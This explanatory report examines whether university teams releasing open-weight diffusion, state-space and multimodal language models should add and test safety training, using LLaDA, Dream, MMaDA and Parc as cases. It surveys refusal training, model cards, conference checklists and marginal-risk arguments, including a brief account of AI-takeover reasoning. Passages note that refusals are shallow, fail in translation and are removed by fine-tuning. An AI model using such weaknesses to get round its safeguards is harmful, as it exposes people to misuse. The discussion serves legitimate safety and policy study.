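# Safety expectations for academic releases of novel-architecture AI models

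## New architectures, open weights and safety training

An open-weight release lets anyone download a trained AI model's weights, the learned numbers that determine how the model behaves. People can then run the model on their own machines and change it by further training. An architecture is the plan by which a model turns input into output, and university groups and small laboratories publish weights mainly to show that a new one works. Recent examples include language models that fill in a whole passage at once instead of writing it word by word, and models that interpret and generate images with one network. Such models often come without safety training, the stage in which developers teach a model to decline or safely handle harmful requests. People who work on AI safety, open research and regulation disagree about whether the lack of safety training matters at this scale, and about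 what a small team should test, disclose or build in before release.

### How a chat model comes to refuse

Developers build a chat model in stages, starting with pretraining, which takes most of the computing. The model learns to predict tokens (words or pieces of words) by training on trillions of them. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) describes what it picks up as broad linguistic competence and world knowledge. The result is a base model, which continues text. Given a question, it may answer or produce more questions in the same style. Instruction tuning then trains it to answer requests, using example requests paired with answers. It learns to refuse at this stage only if some of the example answers are refusals.

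Preference training works from comparisons between answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, which *Large Language Models* (2026) explains for engineers, people rank a model's answers, developers fit a second model to predict those rankings, and the chat model's weights then shift toward answers that score well. Direct preference optimization (DPO) drops the second model. It takes a request q, a preferred answer y⁺ and a rejected answer y⁻, and minimises

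−log σ( β [ log π(y⁺|q)/π₀(y⁺|q) − log π(y⁻|q)/π₀(y⁻|q) ] )

where π is the model in training, π₀ a frozen copy from before, σ the logistic function, and β a constant that sets how strongly the frozen copy holds the new model back. In words, the preferred answer should gain probability relative to the rejected one. The formula needs the probability of a complete answer, a requirement that causes trouble for diffusion models.

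Safety training mostly reuses these tools with different data. The *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) describes a set of over 100,000 preference pairs covering writing, instruction following and safety, some of which taught the model which categories of request to refuse. It reports that refusals written by people inflated the refusal rate and made the model forget other skills. Refusals that the model had generated itself worked without those side effects. A team that simply adds a few thousand stock refusals could therefore end up with a worse model.

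General preference training does not add refusals by default, and it can remove them. *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) compared versions of the same small model that had identical post-training and differed only in the last stretch of pretraining data, which was web text in one branch and safety text in the other. The safety branch lost less of its refusal behaviour during DPO, even though it had not been uniformly more likely to refuse beforehand. Describing a model as "preference-tuned" in a release note therefore does not show whether it is safe.

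Even finished chat models refuse harmful requests inconsistently. In *How I Aligned Your Model*, Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026) tested eight open chat models on 200 requests from HarmBench, a standard set of harmful prompts, in English and in translation. Olmo-3.1-32B-Instruct complied with none of the requests in English but with 13.7% on average in translation. GPT-OSS-20B complied with almost none in any language but refused 31.8% of harmless requests with similar wording. The 31.8% figure may be too high, because human raters accepted only 65% of the "harmless" labels.

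Large companies use other safeguards in addition to training. According to the International AI Safety Report's *Second Key Update* (2025), developers now combine safeguards across training, deployment and later monitoring, so that one failure does less damage. A team that publishes weights gives up most deployment safeguards and monitoring, because the model runs on other people's machines. The team must then rely mainly on the safeguards it built into the data and the weights.

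### Four ways of producing an answer

An autoregressive model writes one token at a time, left to right, and does not revise tokens it has already written. The probability of a passage is p(x) = ∏ p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁), so each token depends on everything before it and nothing after it. Nearly all familiar chat models work this way, and refusal training developed around them. Safety in these models often depends heavily on the first tokens of the response. Once the model has written "I'm sorry, but", it usually completes the refusal. *Beyond Token Positions* (2026) discusses this pattern as "shallow alignment", and *A2D* (2025) notes in its review of earlier work that simple refusal training typically affects only those initial tokens.

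A diffusion language model has no first token in that sense. LLaDA, which Nie, Zhu and colleagues introduced in *Large Language Diffusion Models* (2025), starts from the user's prompt followed by a response made up of blanks. At each step it predicts every blank at once, keeps the predictions with the highest confidence, and blanks out the others again. A word in the middle can therefore be settled before the first word. This means a refusal appears at a particular step as well as a particular position, and *Beyond Token Positions* tracks words such as "sorry" and "can't" along both. The person running the model also chooses how the blanks get filled, which can change its behaviour drastically. Nie and colleagues found that the instruction-tuned LLaDA scored 69.4% on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, with ordinary diffusion sampling and 0% when it had to write strictly left to right.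 Although these scores measure maths rather than refusals, they are a good reason to doubt that a refusal rate measured under one setting will hold under another.

A state-space model also usually generates text from left to right. The Transformer, the design behind most chat models, processes all earlier tokens whenever it generates a new one. A state-space model instead keeps a running state h of fixed size, updates it with each token x, in the simplest form hₜ = A·hₜ₋₁ + B·xₜ, and computes its output from h. Developers can train it on example refusals as they would a Transformer, because the training can influence the opening tokens of its answer in the same way. Methods that modify the network's internals are more likely to fail. A technique that finds and adjusts the attention components involved in refusing cannot work on a model without attention. The information that marks a request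 as harmful must also remain in the compressed state until the answer begins, which might be harder after a long prompt.

A unified multimodal model interprets and generates more than one medium, usually text and images. According to *Representation Learning in Diffusion and Flow-based Model* (2026), it generally has an encoder that converts each kind of input into a common form, a backbone that does the reasoning, and a decoder that turns the result back into text or pixels. The backbone is typically an existing language model such as LLaMA or Qwen, though LLaDA has also been used. Chameleon and Janus turn images into tokens and predict them one by one, as they do with words. MMaDA uses diffusion for both text and images. *Cheers* (2026) groups Show-o with models that generate text autoregressively and images by diffusion. In the type that *Does Understanding Inform Generation in Unified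 Multimodal Models?* (2025) calls "shallow fusion", a vision-language model passes its internal activations to a separate image generator. Models normally refuse requests in text, and a system of this last type could produce an image without writing any.

### LLaDA 8B, a typical release

Nie and colleagues at Renmin University of China built LLaDA with Ant Group, a Chinese financial-technology company, and presented it at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2025. They wanted to know whether abilities such as instruction following depend on generating text from left to right. They trained the 8-billion-parameter model from scratch on 2.3 trillion tokens. This took 130,000 chip-hours on Nvidia H800 data-centre chips, which would cost about $260,000 at an assumed $2 per chip-hour. They ran the 8B training once and did not tune its settings.

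Training compute is usually estimated as 6 × parameters × tokens. This gives about 9.6 × 10²² operations if one leaves out the parameters that only encode vocabulary, as the team did, and 1.1 × 10²³ if one includes them. The small difference matters mainly because the two estimates fall on either side of 10²³, which European guidance on general-purpose models uses as a marker. Trained with this much compute, the base model roughly matched Meta's LLaMA3 8B on MMLU, a broad exam-style test (65.9 against 65.4), and trailed it on BBH, a collection of harder reasoning tasks (49.7 against 62.1).

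The team then instruction-tuned LLaDA on 4.5 million request-and-answer pairs, 1 million annotated by people and 3.5 million synthetic. The team did not follow this with reinforcement-learning alignment, which the LLaMA3, Qwen2.5 and Gemma2 models in its comparison had all undergone. An early version of the paper listed the omission as a limitation and included an impact statement that acknowledged possible misuse.

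Part of the explanation may be technical. DPO needs the probability of a complete answer, which an autoregressive model gives exactly as the product of its token probabilities. LLaDA gives only a bound on that probability. Nie and colleagues estimated the bound by masking the answer at random and averaging, and needed 128 samples for a stable result on most of their likelihood-based tests. Preference training with such estimates is noisier and takes more compute. By June 2026, however, this was no longer much of an obstacle. In *Improved Large Language Diffusion Models*, Nie, Min and colleagues (2026) presented a successor, iLLaDA, pretrained on 12 trillion tokens and then trained for twelve passes over a 25-billion-token instruction corpus. They named four reinforcement-learning methods made for masked diffusion models and wrote that these could be applied directly to iLLaDA, but left that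 for later work. Their stated reason for pursuing it was performance, not safety. The instruction-tuned iLLaDA averaged 67.1 on their benchmarks against 77.1 for Qwen2.5 7B Instruct, and they attributed most of the gap to Qwen's extra alignment stage.

LLaDA's developers did filter its pretraining data for harmful content, which is a safety measure because a model is less likely to reproduce material it never saw. Filtering limits what the model knows but doesn't train it to decline requests. LLaDA may also have learned some refusals by accident if models with safety training wrote part of its synthetic data. "No safety training" means that nobody set out to teach refusals, and the actual refusal rate has to be measured.

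### Three cases that the debate tends to merge

LLaDA 8B Base is a base model, so it hasn't been trained to follow instructions. A user who simply makes a request gets little from it, but one who supplies a few worked examples can get a good deal. When Nie and colleagues included four examples in the prompt, it solved about 70% of the GSM8K problems. Hardly anyone expects a base model to refuse requests. Safety arguments about base models concern the knowledge they contain and how easily other people can fine-tune them.

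LLaDA 8B Instruct is an instruction-tuned model without safety training. This combination worries people most, and reasonably so, because the team trained the model to be helpful without teaching it when to refuse. Arguments for publishing base models for research don't automatically justify this release, so anyone making them also has to explain why the chat version should be published.

Some models are converted from one that had safety training. A team takes an existing chat model, changes how it generates text or attaches an image decoder, trains it some more and publishes the result. The refusals may survive, weaken or vanish, and the team may not know which. But many conversions start from a checkpoint that never had safety training, so the first thing to ask about a converted model is which checkpoint the team started from. Dream 7B, for example, is a diffusion model that its developers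 built from Qwen2.5. Nie and colleagues count its training as Qwen's 18 trillion pretraining tokens plus 0.6 trillion tokens of diffusion tuning. That total includes no post-training, which suggests that Dream inherited Qwen's knowledge without its refusals.

Whether a team never added refusals or eroded them while converting an existing model matters for blame as well as engineering. In the second case, the team has undone someone else's work, perhaps without noticing, and users who recognise the original model's name may assume that its safeguards are still there.

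### Who counts as an academic team

The term "academic" fits these groups only loosely. Of LLaDA's ten authors, three worked at Ant Group, and three of the seven at Renmin did the work while interning at Ant. Two of the four project leaders were at Ant, and the acknowledgements list Ant's research fund alongside Chinese state grants. For iLLaDA, the corporate partner was ByteDance Seed, the AI research arm of TikTok's owner, where the first author was an intern. A rule that exempted universities and bound companies would be hard to apply to either paper.

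Who leads the research and who publishes the weights is a more useful test than affiliation or funding. A team is academic, or a small lab, if researchers at a university, a non-profit or a small independent group direct the work and release the model in their own name as a research result, even when a company lends staff or chips. LLaDA and iLLaDA meet this test because their corresponding authors are at Renmin and the weights are in the Renmin group's repository, though LLaDA is the closer call, since half of its project leaders are at Ant. LLaDA2.0, a family of diffusion models of up to 100 billion parameters converted from an autoregressive model, fails it. *LLaDA2.0* (Bie, Cao and colleagues, 2025) lists four universities beside Ant Group, but 29 of its 31 authors give Ant as an affiliation, and the other two are Renmin professors who also worked on the first LLaDA. It is in effect a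 company release, and Ant has the means to do the safety work expected of a company. The test will give unclear answers for some joint projects, and for those it seems fair to consider which partner could afford the safety work.

### Four positions

Some people think research teams may publish weights without safety training, because such models add little marginal risk (harm beyond what existing models and tools already allow) and other researchers need them unaltered. Others would not require changes to the model, but would require the team to test how it handles harmful requests and publish the results in the model card, the document that states a model's uses, training and limits. A third group would apply requirements only to models above a set level of training compute or measured capability, which would exempt most academic releases. The most demanding position is that every team should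 build in safeguards before release, because nobody can recall the weights once other people have copies.

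## What academic releases now say about safety

Research teams follow broadly similar practices when they publish new kinds of model, although nobody has set rules for doing so. Four releases from 2025 illustrate this. LLaDA is a diffusion model, as is the model presented in *Dream 7B* (Ye, Xie and colleagues, 2025). *MMaDA* (Yang, Tian and colleagues, 2025) uses LLaDA as the backbone of a unified multimodal model. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (Michaelov, Levy and Bergen, 2025) introduces Parc, a family of very small research models trained to compare a Transformer with a state-space model (Mamba-1) and a modern recurrent network (RWKV-4).

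| | LLaDA 8B Instruct | Dream 7B Instruct | MMaDA-8B-MixCoT | Parc |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who took part | Renmin University of China, Ant Group | University of Hong Kong, Huawei Noah's Ark Lab | Princeton, Peking and Tsinghua universities, ByteDance Seed | MIT, UC San Diego |
| Starting point | Trained from scratch | Qwen2.5 7B | LLaDA | Trained from scratch |
| Licence | MIT | Apache-2.0 | MIT | Set out in its documentation |
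| Post-training | 4.5 million instruction pairs | 1.8 million instruction pairs | Fine-tuning on worked reasoning | None |
| Abilities tested | General knowledge and reasoning, maths, code, Chinese | General knowledge and reasoning, maths, code, planning, instruction following | Text reasoning, image understanding, image generation | Word prediction, grammar, simple science and common sense |
| Access | Open download | Open download | Open download | Public repository |
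| Contact on the paper's title page | University address of the corresponding author | Links to code and model only | Personal address of the first author | University addresses of the authors |

These four models cover the main kinds of new architecture, and universities took part in all of them. They are prominent examples rather than a random sample, so they can't be used to estimate what share of academic releases come with safety tests. They also aren't fully independent, because MMaDA inherits what LLaDA learned. Each of the three larger models had a big Chinese technology company as a partner, so a university group working alone might do better or worse.

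### What the teams measure

None of the tests in the table checks whether a model declines a harmful request. In the first version of their paper, from February 2025, Nie and colleagues tested the base version of LLaDA on 15 benchmarks. The closest to a safety test is TruthfulQA, which measures whether a model repeats popular misconceptions. LLaDA scored 46.4 and LLaMA3 8B scored 44.0. The team reported nine benchmarks for the instruction-tuned version, but not TruthfulQA. The paper's sample conversations are also harmless. In one, the model calculates how far a runner gets in eight hours, and in another it quotes a Robert Frost poem and translates it.

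Ye and colleagues tested the base version of Dream on 16 tasks, including Sudoku and planning a trip between European cities, and the chat version on eight. One of the eight, IFEval, measures how faithfully a model follows explicit instructions. Dream scored 62.5 on it, against 59.9 for LLaDA and 74.7 for Qwen2.5. IFEval gives credit for compliance but none for a well-judged refusal. The chat versions of both Dream and LLaDA were tested on fewer tasks than the base versions, although a chat version is more likely to do what a stranger asks.

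The choice has a reasonable explanation. Nie and colleagues matched their tasks and procedures to earlier studies, presumably so that readers could compare the results. They needed those comparisons to argue that diffusion can rival left-to-right generation. They also focused on performance with iLLaDA, which they presented as an answer to LLaDA's weak results against Qwen2 and Qwen2.5.

Safety training can reduce some general ability, as the Index SLM team found. A results table limited to exams, maths and code will show that loss but none of the safety benefit. A team that is short of time and wants its architecture to look competitive therefore has a reason to skip safety training, even if everyone on the team thinks it is worthwhile.

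### What the post-training is for

The results tables for LLaDA and Dream both include a row called "Alignment pairs", which refers to ordinary instruction-tuning data. Nie and colleagues list code, mathematics, instruction following and structured data understanding among the areas LLaDA's pairs cover. A reader who comes from AI safety could easily mistake the row for evidence of safety work.

Dream is harder to classify. Ye and colleagues call their instruction tuning "lightweight" and drew the training pairs from two public collections, Tulu 3 and SmolLM 2. Tulu 3 includes examples of declined requests. If the team kept those examples, Dream received a little unreported safety training; if the team dropped them, it may have received none. Ye and colleagues give the total number of pairs but no breakdown, so readers can't tell which happened, though testing the model on a few hundred harmful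 prompts would have settled the question.

Ye and colleagues started Dream from Qwen's weights and trained it on 580 billion tokens of text, maths and code. Outsiders can inspect those tokens because they all came from open datasets, but Qwen's own pretraining data is closed. Soon after releasing LLaDA, its team said it had no plans to publish the pretraining data, so outsiders can't check how thoroughly the team filtered out harmful content.

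Yang and colleagues did more post-training than either group, and their work weakens the technical excuse for stopping at instruction tuning. The LLaDA team's way of estimating an answer's probability takes too much computing to repeat throughout reinforcement learning. Yang and colleagues instead hide a random share of each answer, change that share from one update to the next, and score the answer as

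(1/M) Σ log p(oₜ | q)

where q is the request and the sum runs over the M hidden tokens oₜ. In words, this is the average log-probability that the model gives to the words it has to fill in. Any single estimate is rough. Over many updates, though, the model practises on answers at every stage from almost blank to almost complete, which is also how it generates text.

By May 2025, Yang and colleagues were using reinforcement learning to improve reasoning and image generation. On school maths problems, the model earned 2.0 points for a correct answer and 0.5 for keeping to the required format. On captioning tasks, they added a tenth of a standard score for how well text and image match. In principle, a team could add a reward for declining harmful requests, although writing a good one is much harder than checking a maths answer. Yang and colleagues also used strong models to screen the reasoning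 examples for fine-tuning, and discarded those that were inaccurate or shallow. That step would also have been a natural place to check for harmful content.

The public weights may not have gone through the reinforcement-learning stage. In November 2025, Gen-Verse's *MMaDA Series* collection on the model-sharing site Hugging Face contained two versions of the original model, a base model and one called MixCoT. The second name matches mixed long chain-of-thought, the paper's term for the fine-tuning step before reinforcement learning. If MixCoT is the model from that step, the paper's headline scores belong to a model that people could not download from the collection. This would matter more for safety results than for maths scores, because later training can erode refusals, as *Similar Models Learn Differently* showed. A refusal rate therefore means little unless the team names the exact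 checkpoint it tested.

### Warnings, and where people would find them

The first version of the LLaDA paper closes with an impact statement of two short paragraphs. The first describes possible applications. In the second, Nie and colleagues list three concerns that they say diffusion models share with traditional language models: the environmental impact of large-scale training, misuse for generating harmful or misleading content, and the amplification of biases in the training data. They call addressing these concerns "critical" to responsible development and deployment. They do not connect the misuse concern to any of their own tests or to any restriction on who may use the model.

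The statement is honest and makes a plausible main claim, that filling in blanks doesn't make an 8-billion-parameter model a different kind of hazard. But the same two paragraphs would suit almost any language model. A downstream developer learns from them that misuse is possible, but not how LLaDA behaves when someone attempts it. The main text of the Dream paper has no statement on misuse. Ye and colleagues end with plans for better post-training, longer contexts and specialised applications.

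Most people who download a model probably start from its Hugging Face page rather than the paper, and the model card is the first thing they see there. GSAI-ML's *LLaDA-8B-Instruct* is the Renmin group's page for the chat model. On 25 February 2025, eleven days after the paper first appeared, the entire card was a licence line between two rows of dashes. The first author, Shen Nie, changed the licence from Apache-2.0 to MIT that day and changed nothing else on the card. So the team had put the misuse concern in writing, but not on the page where people downloaded the weights. The card grew later. dev.co's *LLaDA-8B-Instruct*, a software company's listing based on the October 2025 version, mentions a comparison with LLaMA3 8B.

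The other cards are not much more informative about risk. The card for Dream-org's *Dream-v0-Instruct-7B* consists of the licence, some technical labels, a sentence describing the model as having "top-tier performance", and links to a blog post and the code. The card for *MMaDA-8B-MixCoT* opens with a longer description of the method and what is new about it.

Hugging Face staff sometimes suggest improvements to academic model cards, so the site could in principle ask teams for more information. In *Improve model card*, for example, nielsr proposed three additions to the card for the base version of iLLaDA: a task label, the name of a software library and a link to the paper. These additions help people find and run the model. A single request is little evidence of the site's priorities.

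Licences and access conditions don't fill the gap. The MIT and Apache-2.0 licences allow almost any use, including commercial use, and neither forbids harmful applications. Hugging Face lets a team "gate" a model, so that users must accept terms or request permission before downloading it. dev.co lists both LLaDA Instruct and Dream Instruct as ungated, the latter in *Dream-v0-Instruct-7B*.

Chat versions get far more downloads than base versions. Dream-org's *Dream 7B* collection page showed about 467,000 downloads for the chat model and 12,000 for the base model. For MMaDA, Gen-Verse listed 4,250 for MixCoT and 372 for the base model. dev.co recorded 336,800 downloads of LLaDA Instruct over 30 days. These counts include automated systems that fetch the same files repeatedly, so they overstate the number of users, perhaps by a lot, and one busy testing pipeline could also distort the ratios.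 Still, Dream's ratio of nearly forty to one suggests that an argument for publishing base models would not cover most of the downloads.

Reporting a problem is also harder than it should be. The papers' title pages give authors' addresses or, in Dream's case, links to the code and the model. Someone who found a serious flaw in MMaDA would have to write to its first author's personal e-mail account. That might work well while the author is still interested in the model, but Hugging Face will go on distributing the weights after that.

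### What conferences ask

LLaDA, MMaDA and Parc all appeared in 2025 at NeurIPS, one of the few institutions that directly asks academic teams about safeguards. Authors must fill in a checklist, which NeurIPS publishes with the paper. In Question 11, they state whether the paper describes safeguards for the responsible release of data or models with "a high risk for misuse". The examples given are "pretrained language models, image generators, or scraped datasets", so on a plain reading the question covers every model in the table.

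Authors may answer yes, no or NA, with a short justification. NA means that the paper poses no such risks. In its guidelines for the question, NeurIPS says that high-risk models should be released with the safeguards needed for controlled use, such as requiring users to follow usage guidelines, restricting access, or adding safety filters. But it acknowledges that effective safeguards are difficult and that "many papers do not require this", and asks authors for a good-faith effort.

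Michaelov and colleagues answered yes, citing documentation that describes acceptable uses of the code, dataset and models. This seems ample for Parc, and the team could fairly have answered NA. Each model has between 130 and 169 million parameters and was trained on about 2.1 billion tokens, which took roughly 2 × 10¹⁸ operations, some 50,000 times fewer than LLaDA. None of the models can usefully follow instructions. The team also screened the sentences in its test dataset with a toxicity classifier, which protects users of the dataset but has no effect on the models.

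A paper on an 8-billion-parameter chat model could give the same answer, because NeurIPS lists usage guidelines as a safeguard and its question doesn't distinguish between models by size, capability or post-training. A "yes" may therefore refer to a tested safety filter or to a paragraph in a readme file, and readers have to check the justification to find out which.

NeurIPS only weakly enforces the safeguards question on its checklist. It rejects submissions that omit the checklist, but it asks reviewers to treat the answers as one factor among many and accepts a properly justified "no". It warns that reviewers will not look kindly on a "no" or NA to the first question, which asks whether the abstract and introduction reflect the paper's actual contributions, but it attaches no such warning to the safeguards question. A conscientious reviewer could still object to a careless answer, but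 would find little in the rules to support the objection.

Other parts of the checklist encourage release. Under reproducibility, NeurIPS tells authors who contribute a new large language model that other researchers need a way to either use it or rebuild it, and it lists publishing a checkpoint as one option. For closed models, it accepts access limited to registered users. A gated release could therefore satisfy both the reproducibility and safeguards questions, though it would be less convenient.

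Under its question on broader impacts, NeurIPS considers it legitimate to expect a discussion of deepfakes in a paper on a better image generator, but not in one on a generic algorithm that merely speeds up training. This distinction matters for new architectures because papers like LLaDA's fall on both sides of it. The scientific contribution is a general way of modelling text, which resembles the generic algorithm, but the accompanying download is a working chat model. Researchers who think of their work as a general method can sincerely overlook the chat model. It would be more sensible to judge the paper and the weights separately.

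ACL, the leading conference in computational linguistics, uses a different form. *LLaDA 1.5* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), the Renmin group's follow-up on preference training for diffusion models, answers yes to the question about whether it discusses potential risks, and points to a section on ethical considerations. It gives the same answer to a question about checking its data for offensive content and personal information. The shortened form that ACL used in 2026 has no question about safeguards on a released model, whereas NeurIPS requires authors to describe both a risk and what they did about it.

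Even a strict conference would usually intervene after a model's weights were already public. LLaDA's chat model had its own download page by 25 February 2025. The paper's last revision appeared on 18 October, and the conference took place after that. In the meantime, reviewers could have improved the paper by insisting on a refusal test, but they could not have withdrawn copies of the weights that people already had.

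## The case for releasing models without safety training

Hardly anyone argues outright that a research team should skip refusal training. The case comes from broader defences of open weights. The argument is roughly that a small research model gives a would-be misuser almost nothing that stronger free models don't already offer, while other researchers need the weights, preferably without refusal training, to find out how a new architecture behaves. On this view, teaching the model to refuse also makes the team's intended comparison less clear, and takes time that a few students and postdocs may not have.

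Hugging Face made much of this case in 2024, when the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration asked for comments on powerful models with public weights. The company makes money partly by hosting such models, so it has an interest in the answer. It wrote that the risks of open-weight models are in most cases similar to those of other software and depend on context, and it wanted policy to target harmful uses whether or not the weights are public. But it did not advise teams to skip safety training. It wrote that post-training methods such as reinforcement learning from human feedback have "an important role" in making misuse harder, though they are not very robust.

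The academic version of this case centres on marginal risk. In *Considerations for Governing Open Foundation Models*, Bommasani, Kapoor and colleagues (2023) called it the critical question and found little evidence either way. They also warned that licensing or liability for downstream harm would probably hurt open developers most. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) examined the subject more fully in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*. Princeton and Stanford researchers led that work, and their 23 co-authors included staff of Hugging Face, Meta and Mozilla.

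### Marginal risk, step by step

Marginal risk is a difference between two worlds, one with the release and one without, so the answer depends heavily on what people could already do in the world without it. Kapoor and colleagues borrowed from threat modelling in computer security and split the estimate into six steps:

1. Name the threat: who would misuse the model, how, and with what resources.
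2. Establish how much of this harm already happens without open models.
3. List the defences that already exist, from spam filters to criminal law.
4. Look for evidence of what open models add, given those existing harms and defences. The comparison can be with web search, with older tools, or with the same model behind a company's controlled interface.
5. Ask how easily defenders could adapt, including by using open models themselves.
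6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

They checked seven earlier studies of misuse against this list and found six incomplete. Stanford HAI, a university institute that published a plain summary of the work, singled out an MIT study of biological risk as a cautionary tale because it had not compared open models with closed models or with searching the web. An incomplete study may still be right, but it can't show on its own that open models add risk.

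The shortage of good studies should also worry people on the other side, since it doesn't show that the risk is low. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) argues that the lack of any widespread catastrophic misuse of open weights observed so far is not evidence of safety. The studies haven't improved much. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, note that most evaluations still don't systematically compare models with existing tools.

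A risk assessment can also go out of date. In February 2024, Kapoor and colleagues judged that open models added little risk in automated searches for software flaws. Attackers already had tools for this, defenders could use the same ones, and the team knew of no evidence that criminals had succeeded at it with open models. They stated their assumption that defenders would keep better access to the best tools. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August 2026 the open-weight models GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 could do many of the same coding and agent tasks as leading closed models. The 2024 assessment can't simply be carried over to models like those, though whether it still holds for a small research model is a separate question.

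### An 8-billion-parameter text model in late 2026

Suppose a university group releases a chat model like LLaDA 8B Instruct without training it to refuse harmful requests. Two threats are enough for the first step of the argument: a petty criminal who wants convincing scam emails, and someone with little training who wants help making a biological weapon.

These people could already download other open models. In August 2025, Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, compiled scores for open models that run on a single gaming graphics card costing under $2,500. LLaDA isn't in the data, but LLaMA3 8B is a fair stand-in, since the two base models scored about the same on MMLU. The scores below are from GPQA Diamond, a test of very hard science questions with four possible answers each, so guessing earns about 25%.

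| Open model | Released | Parameters | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | April 2024 | 8 billion | 30% |
| DeepSeek R1 0528 (Qwen3 8B) | May 2025 | 8 billion | 61% |
| gpt-oss-20B | August 2025 | 22 billion | 62% |
| Qwen3 30B-A3B-2507 | July 2025 | 31 billion | 71% |
| EXAONE 4.0 32B | July 2025 | 32 billion | 74% |

So a model of LLaDA's size could already do twice as well more than a year ago. Epoch AI cautions that developers are more likely to tune small open models for particular benchmarks, so the real gap may be narrower than the gap in scores. It would have to be much narrower to change the conclusion. Newer research models are catching up slowly. The 2026 model iLLaDA still trails Qwen2.5 7B, from 2024.

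The best open models are much further ahead. Epoch AI put Kimi K2.6, released in April 2026, at 151.6 on a scale that combines many benchmarks, slightly above GPT-5's 150.0. It also found that the best open-weight models had trailed closed ones by an average of four months since January. In June 2026, *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) found that the open model GLM-5.2 scored 51 on a different index, level with a closed model from 3.4 months earlier, while the best closed model scored 60. Epoch AI estimates that Kimi K2.5, the predecessor of K2.6, took 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations to train, about fifty times as many as LLaDA.

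Kimi is a somewhat unfair comparison, though, because few scammers own the hardware to run a model that large, whereas LLaDA runs on a good home computer. For ordinary people, the fair comparison is with the models in the table, and a research model does worse than those too.

Unlike LLaDA, most of those stronger models were trained to refuse harmful requests, but in many cases other people have already removed the refusals. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, report thousands of open-weight text models tuned specifically to disable safeguards. The scammer can therefore use a model that is more capable than LLaDA and no more likely to refuse.

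Existing defences work about as well against LLaDA's output as against text from any other source. E-mail filters catch phishing whether a person or a model wrote it. Kapoor and colleagues suggest that information may not be the main barrier to biological weapons, and that interventions later on the path to an attack might be stronger. They cite two studies from 2024 in which language models gave no significant advantage over the internet in finding the relevant information. Those results are weak evidence about the large models of late 2026, but they are more relevant to a research model whose science scores are probably not far above guessing.

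The sixth step is where a new architecture makes a difference. Benchmark scores measure what a model knows and how well it reasons. A diffusion model might also write bulk text more cheaply or evade detectors built for autoregressive output, and the scores wouldn't show either. Tse and colleagues list a change of architecture among the events that should prompt developers to repeat the affected safety tests instead of relying on old ones.

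For text, the marginal risk of one such release looks very low. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, by the Chinese safety group Concordia AI and GLM developer Z.AI, calls only for "lighter-touch measures" for releases well below the frontier, such as simplified evaluation and self-governance by the community. That is still more than nothing, as is the rule at Hugging Face, which told the US government that it mandates documentation for anything with over 10,000 downloads. However, Dream's chat model reached many times that number with a single sentence of description on its card.

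Judging releases one at a time is also a problem because, as Tse and colleagues point out, small increases in risk can add up even when each release looks acceptable. This hardly matters for text models at LLaDA's level, because releasing many weak models doesn't make the strongest one stronger. It matters much more when each release moves the baseline a little, since the next team then measures itself against the new baseline.

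### What researchers need from the weights

Even a low-risk release needs some benefit to justify it. Kapoor and colleagues argue that access to a model's weights is essential for several kinds of research on interpretability (how a model works inside), security and safety. Safety measures can hinder such work. One group they cite used models without safety filters to simulate human behaviour online, including toxic speech, because most closed models would have suppressed the output.

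Hugging Face adds practical reasons. Researchers need direct access to a model to measure its energy use on controlled hardware or check how much training text it has memorised. Developing a new test also takes many attempts, which cost far less on a local model. The company developed its own tests for bias in image generators this way before trying them on commercial systems. It also complains that hidden processing around a commercial model can confound research findings. But that complaint is about software wrapped around a model, such as automatic prompt rewriting, and doesn't show that refusals trained into published weights also confound findings.

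Researchers have a more direct reason to want a model without refusal training when the architecture is new, because they need one to test whether refusal training works there. Open weights have already made such studies possible for diffusion models. A base model is enough if researchers can do their own instruction tuning, but a chat model released without refusal training saves outsiders that work.

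In 2025, AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt extended the research argument to open-weight models that could significantly help amateurs make biological weapons. He guessed that releasing such models would kill about 100,000 people a year in expectation, mostly through a small added chance of a severe pandemic. He still thought the benefits were probably larger, because outside researchers could use the weights to reduce the risk that later AI systems escape human control, and the public would see sooner what AI can do. The research benefits he listed included access to "helpful-only" models, which are not trained to refuse requests.

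He argued only that people who worry most about losing control of AI shouldn't campaign against such releases at that level of capability, and he did not advocate the releases themselves. He expected open weights to become harmful at higher levels, for instance once models can greatly speed up AI research. His argument depends heavily on his estimate of roughly a 30% chance of an AI takeover, and a reader who thinks that figure far too high has little reason to accept the tradeoff. He also thought the benefits would shrink substantially if companies gave safety researchers better access to closed models. He called it unacceptable for a company to release a model that strong without testing it properly and making a serious effort to limit the danger.

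Releasing LLaDA certainly does far less harm than releasing the models Greenblatt defends, but it also brings less benefit unless new architectures turn out to matter for safety, so that defense does not automatically extend to LLaDA. One reply to Greenblatt was that safety researchers had barely used the largest open models and mostly worked with ones of 8 to 32 billion parameters. If so, small models provide much of the research value, though it comes mainly from popular Transformers that many groups already study.

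The research argument doesn't require that everyone be able to download a chat model without refusals. A team could openly publish the base model and a chat model with refusals, and share the version without refusals only with researchers who request it. Hugging Face recommends gated repositories as a convenient balance between easy access for legitimate researchers and a limited release. The delay would annoy people, and someone on the team would have to read the requests. Still, the research argument supports this arrangement more than it supports the ungated chat models that LLaDA and Dream released.

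### Clean comparisons and scarce time

Scientific comparison is a good reason to release base models without safety training. A team testing whether diffusion can match left-to-right generation should change as little else as possible, and refusal training is one more thing that could differ. But teams can make that comparison before any instruction tuning, so the argument is weaker for instruction-tuned models.

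Chat models are already hard to compare across architectures, because developers use different instruction data and the models LLaDA was compared with had extra alignment training. A team worried that refusals will lower its scores could report results from before and after safety training. Readers would then learn the size of that effect on the new architecture, which is itself an interesting result.

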